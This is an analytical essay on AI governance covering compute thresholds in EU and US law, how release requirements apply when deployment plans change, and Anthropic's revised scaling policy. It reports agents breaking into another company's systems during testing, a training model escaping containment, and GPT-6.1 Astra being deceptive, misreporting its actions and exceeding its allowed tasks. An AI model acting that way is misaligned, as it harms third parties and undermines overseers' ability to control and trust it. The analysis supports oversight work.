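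If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the AI Act Service Desk says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Under Article 52, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. An outside estimate that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP does not establish its legal status, because the estimate may be wrong or the provider may have successfully contested the presumption.

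The 10^25 FLOP threshold also affects companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company can become responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but often it cannot find out that figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, for a model with systemic risk, the company should then use a third of the legal threshold, currently about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, this figure would also rise tenfold, and some companies that modify powerful models would no longer be covered, which a review of only the original developers would miss.

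### Ten times higher in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it set a lower threshold of 10^23, because a fairly small model might help someone design a dangerous organism. The order required the Commerce Department to update the reporting conditions regularly, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

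California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to pass any change. The European Commission can itself amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

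The two approaches also treat models below their compute thresholds differently. In Europe, the underlying test is capability, and 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets it, so a model below the threshold can still qualify. In California, 10^26 operations is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 is not a frontier model however capable it is. California's rule therefore relies much more heavily on the assumption that capability follows compute, but it is easier to apply because nobody has to assess capability.

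### Compute as a testing interval

AI companies have used compute to decide when to repeat their own safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations after a twofold increase.

Effective compute adjusts the count of training operations for better methods. If a company uses twice as many operations and a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. The interval goes out of date more slowly than a fixed number because it accounts for these efficiency gains and the company always measures it from the last model it tested. But the company has to estimate its own efficiency gains, and an underestimate delays the next test.

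OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 dropped the twofold compute step and tied testing to new releases and to significant changes in capability or deployment. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its fourfold compute step as one of two triggers for a preliminary check, alongside six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports in February 2026. Testing on a schedule is sometimes done when little has changed, but it also catches improvements that add almost nothing to the compute count.

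### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding training methods that need fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, the calculation is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

C(0) is the compute needed at the start, g is the factor by which it falls each year, and t is the number of years. If a capability needs 10^25 FLOP at the start and g is 3, it needs 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years. A model with that capability would then be far below the European threshold. It would still be above 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission's guidelines use to help identify general-purpose models, but a little over four years from the start it would be below that too.

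The yearly drop in the compute needed for a given capability is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At 60, the same capability would need about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, 8,000 times less than at 3. Lawmakers can't solve the problem by writing an automatic yearly reduction into the rule, because nobody knows which rate to use.

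Lowering the threshold by hand works only up to a point. *The Closing Window* warns that as the compute needed falls, developers will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that no regulator monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough, a compute rule would have to cover everyone who owned one.

Despite efficiency gains, a developer with more compute can still expect to do better than one using the same methods with less. The problem arises when a rule uses compute to compare models that use different methods or come from different years.

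Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimated that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had put more effort into a later stage of training, where each operation was then bringing larger gains. It expected OpenAI to use more compute again in later models, so the drop was probably temporary. But a compute threshold applies to each model separately, and one set between these two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.

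### Improvements that the count misses

A model can also become more useful after training, without any change to its parameters, if it uses more compute when it runs. The simplest way is to let it try repeatedly. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a piece of software in 5% of its attempts, and a separate program can check whether each answer is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

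1 − 0.95^n

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. The user pays for the 50 attempts, and the training compute stays the same. Repeated attempts help less with tasks such as medical advice, where no program can reliably pick out the right answer.

*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they are right for even a few dangerous tasks, that difference would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one. The paper also finds that no existing compute rule bases a duty on the compute a model uses when it runs.

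One proposal is to count both kinds. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of logarithms:

capability index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(running compute)

If training and inference compute are weighted equally, using 100 times more compute to run a model makes up for training it with 100 times less. The paper calls the measure imperfect. A regulator would have to choose the weights, which probably differ between tasks. The measure is also hard to apply because the developer knows the training compute before release, but customers may decide afterwards how long to run the model.

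Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). This is far below the one-third figure in the European guidelines. Someone who removes a model's safeguards through a small modification could therefore greatly affect its safety without becoming responsible under that test. However, the guidelines treat the figure as an indication, not a strict limit.

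Distillation causes a different problem, because a small model trained on a large model's outputs gains some of the large model's ability for much less compute. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller version still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger version it came from did. New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered some models distilled from frontier models even if their own training used fewer than 10^26 operations. Both approaches are easiest to apply when the developer discloses where the small model came from. A company that copies a competitor's model through the competitor's public chatbot has a reason to hide this, and it wouldn't know how much compute the competitor had used.

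The second assumption in the table, that a model's capability is fixed by training, is therefore the weakest of the three. Erben and colleagues still support compute thresholds but acknowledge that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened, partly because companies now use so much computation to help models reason and to generate training data.

### More than a handful of companies

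The European Commission said in a July 2025 version of its questions and answers on the Act that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. It estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, which is a lot for a university but not for a large technology company.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. One company may release several models, but each additional model needs its own evaluations, which the AI Office has to check.

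Checking compute is harder than the case for using it suggests. Compute may be easier to verify than capability, but that helps only if someone verifies it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament say that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

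Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, also weaken the assumption. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were, on average, about three months behind the best models. A company that could never afford to train a model at the threshold can download one and run it. Rules aimed at the few leading developers may therefore give everyone else only a short time to prepare before similar capabilities become widely available.

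### Covering too much and too little

These changes do not all call for the same correction. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because a worrying capability requires that much compute, and training methods then triple in efficiency each year. Three years later, developers release four models. The third column gives the compute each would have needed with the original methods.

| Model | Training compute | Equivalent with the original methods | Above the threshold? |
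|---|---|---|---|
| A: a leading company's newest model | 5 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^28 | Yes |
| B: an ordinary commercial model | 2 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| C: a small model using the latest methods | 5 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^25 | No |
| D: a large model using three-year-old methods | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

No single compute threshold sorts all four models correctly by capability. The rule covers D but not C, although C is slightly more capable. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt D, but also B, which is far more capable than C or D. Lowering it to 4 × 10^23 would cover C, but probably also many harmless models that use compute inefficiently.

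Something similar has happened in practice. According to a statement quoted in an analysis of the Act by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models probably exceed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

Whether the rule should cover B depends on its purpose. If it is meant to find the most advanced models, it should no longer cover B, because A is so far ahead. If it is meant to find models with the original worrying capability, it should still cover B, and it should cover C too. The durability test for waste glass raised the same difficulty about how broadly to describe a purpose.

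The AI Act mostly supports the relative reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model does not become less dangerous when somebody releases a better one. If a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, it can still do so when it is only the fiftieth best, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

### Raising, keeping or replacing the threshold

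France and Germany have pushed to raise the European threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Both governments have an obvious economic interest, but Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned about the technology's dangers, also support revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it.

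Erben and colleagues offer a more principled version of the idea. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time. This would give a small regulator a manageable list and avoid the need to estimate efficiency gains. But it would also make a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. A company starting a long training run might not know whether its model would rank 15th or 25th when finished.

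Raising the threshold would also remove the presumption for models that fall below the new figure, and many of them would lose the duties as well. Article 51 directs the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to follow a capability, because models need less compute to reach that capability, while cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it, because more firms can pass it. The article does not include the condition about overall protection that applies when the Commission removes a high-risk use. The Commission could still apply that condition voluntarily by listing the models that would drop out and checking whether any should stay covered because of what they can do.

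One argument for replacing compute thresholds is that they depart from the AI Act's original design. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, points out that the Act was neutral between technologies until lawmakers added the thresholds for general-purpose models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's stronger criticism that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

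Capability tests would measure what the rule is about more directly than compute does, but they have their own weaknesses. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, says that benchmarks quickly become too easy, that new ones keep replacing them, and that nobody has standardised them. It therefore supports compute as an imperfect measure for now, with a capability test as an option. Developers also cannot test a model before it exists, but they can estimate its compute when they commit money to training it. A regulator that wants security in place before training ends needs a measure that is available by then.

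This favours keeping compute as a first filter, which is also the position of *Beyond Training*. Like Kelly and McDermid's rules for tracing a change, a compute threshold can flag too much, as long as a provider with a harmless model can rebut the presumption quickly. Models below the threshold need another way to be brought under the rules, such as designation after tests or a warning from outside experts. Europe has both on paper, but California has only the threshold, so an outdated number does more damage there.

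The Commission raised a compute figure while preparing its guidelines. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an early draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose, and the final version of July 2025 used 10^23. The first of the two models described above, at 7.5 × 10^22, would have met the draft figure but not the final one. The 10^25 figure in the Act is harder to change than the guidelines because amending it requires a delegated act.

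The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on updating the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not change Article 51. In August the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

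In late November 2026, the official online text still set the threshold at 10^25. The Commission's scientific panel, which can alert it to risky models below the threshold, met on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control among the subjects discussed, but does not mention the threshold. The Commission's public position at the start of December was therefore that it could amend the figure when necessary, and it had announced no date for doing so.

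## AI release requirements when the planned deployment changes

When a developer changes its plan for who will use a model, some of its safety work may no longer fit. Much of that work goes into release requirements, the conditions a developer must meet before making a model available in a stated way. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of one model and limited access to the most dangerous abilities of another to a small group of testers. A reviewer assessing such a change needs to know which requirements protected people only from the model's customers and which would still protect people if the model had no customers.

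### What a public release requires

Suppose a developer plans to offer a model to the public through a website. It will keep the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, on its own computers. It sets eight requirements:

- **Misuse filters:** separate programs block dangerous requests and answers.
- **Refusals:** training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- **User monitoring:** staff and software look for people who keep seeking dangerous help.
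- **Capability evaluations:** testers measure what the model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software.
- **Alignment tests:** testers check whether the model stays within its instructions and reports its actions honestly.
- **Weight security:** the company protects the weights from theft.
- **Containment:** the model runs on isolated computers during testing.
- **Documentation:** the company records its tests, results and decisions.

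According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model with strong hacking abilities could cause serious harm if people misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody authorised. The company was writing about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and pointed out that unauthorised actions are a danger during internal development as well as after release.

The sorting test for the glass criteria relies largely on the distinction between use-based and process-based requirements. A requirement that only prevents misuse by the public is use-based. One that prevents unauthorised actions during training and testing is process-based, because the danger comes from how the company makes and checks the model. Several of the eight criteria prevent both.

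### Harm without a release

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* says the model involved was unreleased. Cancelling its release would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

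Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped research in which its leading models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each piece of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release.

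Astra had no part in the break-in, but it faced the strictest controls because of its own hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements. Astra was still weeks from release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model at its highest risk level, Critical, "irrespective of deployment plans". In September, Astra became the first model the company placed at that level.

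Containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training got past restrictions meant to keep it offline and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. Under the standards that Help Net Security described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that standard covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

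OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The Control Room makes a decision to stop take effect faster, but staff still have to make that decision.

Internal use can be risky even when the model works on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited number of employees used for long-running work. It failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited use. Employees can also connect a model to things the public can't reach. IT之家 lists the company's code, internal infrastructure and Slack messages. A model with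 a few hundred internal users may therefore have more opportunity to cause some kinds of harm than the same model with a million customers.

### Four changes of plan

The table below shows what should happen to each requirement if the developer abandons the public release for one of four other plans. It is original analysis, not a summary of any company's policy. "Not enough" means the requirement can no longer serve its purpose and the developer needs some other protection.

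| Requirement | Internal use only | Vetted users only | Published weights | Deletion of every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Narrow | Narrow | Not enough | Retire |
| Refusals | Narrow | Narrow | Not enough | Retire |
| User monitoring | Keep | Keep | Not enough | Retire |
| Capability evaluations | Keep | Keep | Keep, and test modified copies | Retire |
| Alignment tests | Keep | Keep | Keep | Retire |
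| Weight security | Keep | Keep | Retire at publication | Retire |
| Containment | Keep | Keep | Keep for the developer's own tests | Retire |
| Documentation | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Misuse filters can be worth keeping even when a model is only used internally, by employees the developer knows and can dismiss, because a filter can also interrupt an agent that starts attacking something on its own. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, based on tests it ran afterwards. It has an interest in saying so, since this makes the products look safe, but the claim is plausible because a filter can block hacking whether or not a customer asked for it. Researchers do need honest answers to dangerous questions when they measure what the model can do. The developer should therefore switch off filters and refusals only for experiments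 that need this, and only where containment is strong.

User monitoring is still useful when a model is used only inside a company. It can detect a stolen employee account, and the company can use the same records to see what agents are doing. But monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. A developer that has just lost the income from a release will be tempted to save this money, even though its employees may be giving the model more access than customers would have given it.

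The case for relaxing alignment tests is that employees understand the model's weaknesses and will notice if it misbehaves. OpenAI's long-running model gives this some support, because internal use did reveal the failures, but only after the model had taken unwanted actions. OpenAI has since tightened its requirements, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

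Publishing a model's weights changes the release requirements most. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can remove its refusals with a little training. Capability evaluations then have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Tests of the version on the developer's website would be poor evidence of what the modified model can do.

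The entry for weight security is unusual because publishing the weights does exactly what the requirement was meant to prevent. The requirement then lapses permanently, since guarding a file that anyone can download is pointless, but that cannot be a reason to publish. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed a model with downloadable weights to allow more safety tests, noting that a company can't pull weights back once they are out. A developer should finish every other check in the same column before retiring this one, and it must still guard any unpublished versions of the model.

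A developer that deletes a model may still have backups, copies saved at earlier stages of training, and smaller models trained on the deleted model's answers. If it keeps any of these, most of the requirements still apply to them. The documentation requirement still applies even after complete deletion, because if investigators later find signs of a break-in at another company, the records may be the only way to establish whether the deleted model was responsible. The batch numbers on the bakery's coating tins had a similar second use.

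### A cancelled release: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says that it also wrote better and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits.

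GPT-6.1 failed the required alignment tests, so its release was cancelled. The cancellation was no reason to drop the tests, since they had worked as intended. The filters and monitoring for future customers did lose their immediate purpose, because the model would have no customers.

thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and create later GPT-6 models from it. A base model is the product of the first, largest stage of training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after that stage, so a stolen base model may be easier to misuse than the finished product. OpenAI therefore still has to protect the weights and contain the model during further training. It also has to repeat the alignment tests afterwards, because the new training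 could fix the old faults or create others.

The intended use soon returned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the company rated the model Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, and the company tightened its filters and expanded its monitoring in response.

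The next release came only seven weeks after the cancellation. In the formula for the dam's sirens, the chance that the use would return within a year was close to 100%. A company in this position would gain very little by dismantling the filters for a cancelled model, and might have to rebuild them in a hurry. At most, it should suspend work that applies only to the cancelled version, such as instructions for customers.

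### One model with different safeguards

A developer can also go ahead with a release but change who receives which abilities. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers generally. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that its most powerful hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI planned to later extend them to more people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

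This is narrowing in the sense used for vehicle standards. The filter still applies to most people, with an exception for those whose work it would obstruct. OpenAI had a good reason to make the exception, since it expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work that protects computers from attack. If the filter prevents a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw, an attacker who found it without Astra may be able to exploit it.

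Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Separate names make it easier to tell customers which rules apply. But if two products run on the same weights, a thief who copies the weights gets the same abilities from either product, so the developer has to base weight security on what the model can do with the fewest safeguards.

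The results of capability evaluations also depend on which version of the model is tested. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI notes that its hacking results show what the model can do with Daybreak Blue access, not in its default public form. That is the right version to test when deciding how much security the model needs, because testing only the public version could make the model look much weaker than the one vetted users receive. Testers need the public version to judge the public filters. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also puts filters and monitoring around Astra because the model did not refuse the other 8.5%.

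Checking that only vetted testers can use a model is harder than checking whether a car has a steering wheel, because a trusted tester may change jobs, lend a colleague a password or lose control of an account. A tester's exception should therefore expire unless the developer confirms that the tester still needs it, and it should cover only the work that justified it. For example, a tester who looks for flaws in web browsers has no obvious need for a model that answers questions about dangerous viruses.

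### When an AI safety case needs revising

The table sorts requirements one at a time, but a safety case has to show that the combination is good enough. Researchers have adapted safety cases to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case by reference to deployment "in a given context". Anthropic's sketches of AI safety cases adopt a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute that refers to "a given application in a given environment".

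On either definition, a change of application or environment is enough to require another review of the safety case. An argument that a model is safe for customers on a website does not establish that it is safe for an engineer who connects it to the company's servers. In Goal Structuring Notation, the reviewer would strike out the context item for the website and question everything that depends on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment, even if the developer never releases it. A developer that cancels a release but uses the model internally for such tasks has therefore still deployed it and needs a safety argument for that use.

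New evidence can also undermine a safety case when the context stays the same. Evaluations of OpenAI's long-running model missed failures that employees later reported. Any safety case that relied on those evaluations would have needed revision as soon as the failures were reported, even if OpenAI had not changed the model or its users.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would extend this kind of argument to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they apply to reinforcement learning and recommend, among other things:

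- checking training data by hand as well as with AI
- tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that can block a run
- storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them
- alerting a person on call and automatically pausing a run when an agent does something harmful

Thezvi adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve training runs, and that the documents would record dissent and the remaining risks. A run would then need a written argument before it started, as a reactor does before it operates.

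OpenAI's proposal was tentative. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that it was still working on a framework for them. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The document also says that frontier training should have no live internet access.

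These stages fit the findings of the sorting test quite well. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and puts more weight on alignment as the model gains more access. Reviewers can therefore check at each transition whether the protections suit the next setting. But reviews held only when a model advances could miss changes within a stage. For example, an employee who connects an internal model to the payroll system changes its environment without moving it to external deployment. Changes like this need to trigger their own review, and the number of systems a model can reach might be a useful indicator of the kind Leveson recommends.

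Thezvi thinks the September list is good but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would improve the evidence considerably, because an agent that tries to escape 40 times and is contained each time would look safe if only successful escapes were recorded. Recording the attempts would show that only one layer of protection is working.

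### Changed use under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter describes each covered model's risks and safeguards in a report to the AI Office. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

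If a developer switches a planned release from the public to vetted users but gives them a version connected to new hacking tools, the integration would be a reason to revise the report, even though restricting access may reduce other risks. It is less clear which requirements apply when a developer cancels a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets European and Californian rules, covers models that it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that those cases matter, but the framework might not cover an employee's misuse of an unreleased model.

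Under the code, a company can also do less work on a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The company must know enough about the earlier model to compare the two, and must have no good reason to think the new one is riskier. This is sensible for a minor update, since repeating every test would take experts away from models that need them more.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows how such a comparison could go wrong. It directly succeeded a model that OpenAI had assessed and released less than a month earlier, and it was better at several things. But it was also more deceptive and less careful about its limits, which someone who assumed it was about as safe because of its name and family would have missed. A company should therefore have fresh alignment results before it claims that two models are similar, even if it can skip the longer and more expensive evaluations.

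### Developers as judges of their own exemptions

Each decision in the table depends on someone judging that a requirement no longer applies, and at present the developer usually makes that judgment. The developer knows the model best, but it also pays for the safeguards and competes with companies that might not. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisory group. OpenAI can also change the framework, and The Free Press Journal reported in August that the company was rewriting it. A cancelled release makes the problem worse, because no customers can complain if the developer quietly switches off a safeguard.

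OpenAI could reply that it has applied its requirements even when this was expensive. It gave up the October release of GPT-6.1, and Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. These are real sacrifices, but the cancelled release is weaker evidence than it appears. Thezvi reports that Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company has a commercial reason to withhold a product that misleads its customers, but less commercial reason to keep paying to contain a model it will never sell.

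A good argument for letting developers decide routine questions is that outsiders could not do so quickly or well. Outsiders may not know which experiment needs a filter turned off, and showing them everything could spread the information that weight security is supposed to protect. But this is not a reason to keep them from seeing the decisions afterwards.

Developers have accepted some outside scrutiny in principle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three stated an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI's November post says that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027,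 according to thezvi. Because the companies would be writing standards for themselves, the body's value will depend on whether it has independent members and can see what happens inside each company.

A reasonable compromise would make safeguards easier to add than to remove. A developer could add a safeguard or pause a model at any time. To retire or narrow a safeguard, the developer would have to record the reason and show it to an evaluator who could object, much as an American agency has to explain why it is removing a rule. For urgent work, the developer could suspend a safeguard for a few days while the evaluator reviewed the case, provided that the model stayed contained. The embedded evaluators that the EU's AI Office is studying could do this job, but they would need the right to see a model after its release had been cancelled, because the developer might otherwise end their access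 at that point.

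## AI developers' commitments that assumed others would follow

AI developers sometimes set limits for themselves that hurt their business because they expect competitors to adopt similar limits or governments to require them. If neither happens, a developer may argue that its limit loses it customers without making anyone safer. Anthropic made this kind of argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

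### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It tied safeguards to what a model could do, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In version 2.2 of the policy (2025), the company still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards.

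The pledge had narrow exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

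Anthropic also hoped the policy would have effects well beyond its own models. When it announced version 3.0, it listed these hopes and gave its view of how each had turned out (Anthropic, 2026).

| Hope | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The policy would push Anthropic to build better safeguards | It did, including filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones |
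| The policies would influence laws | California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish safety frameworks |
| Models that reached a dangerous level would create agreement about the risks | This mostly failed, because tests could not show clearly whether a model had reached it |
| Governments would help with the most difficult safeguards | The US government acted slowly and gave priority to competitiveness |

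In biology, for example, the tests did not settle how risky Anthropic's models were. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

A company that had promised to pause until it was secure against the most capable governments might have to pause indefinitely. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes such security as "currently not possible" and says that it will probably require help from national security agencies.

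Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly changing the policy before any model reached the levels that required them was more honest than quietly weakening the definitions would have been.

### What replaced the pledge

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the change from its previous policy as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It says the previous policy required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

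Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its remaining promises to delay a model are in an appendix and depend on competitors. The last row of this table follows from the other three rows and is not in the policy.

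| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
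| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No delay |

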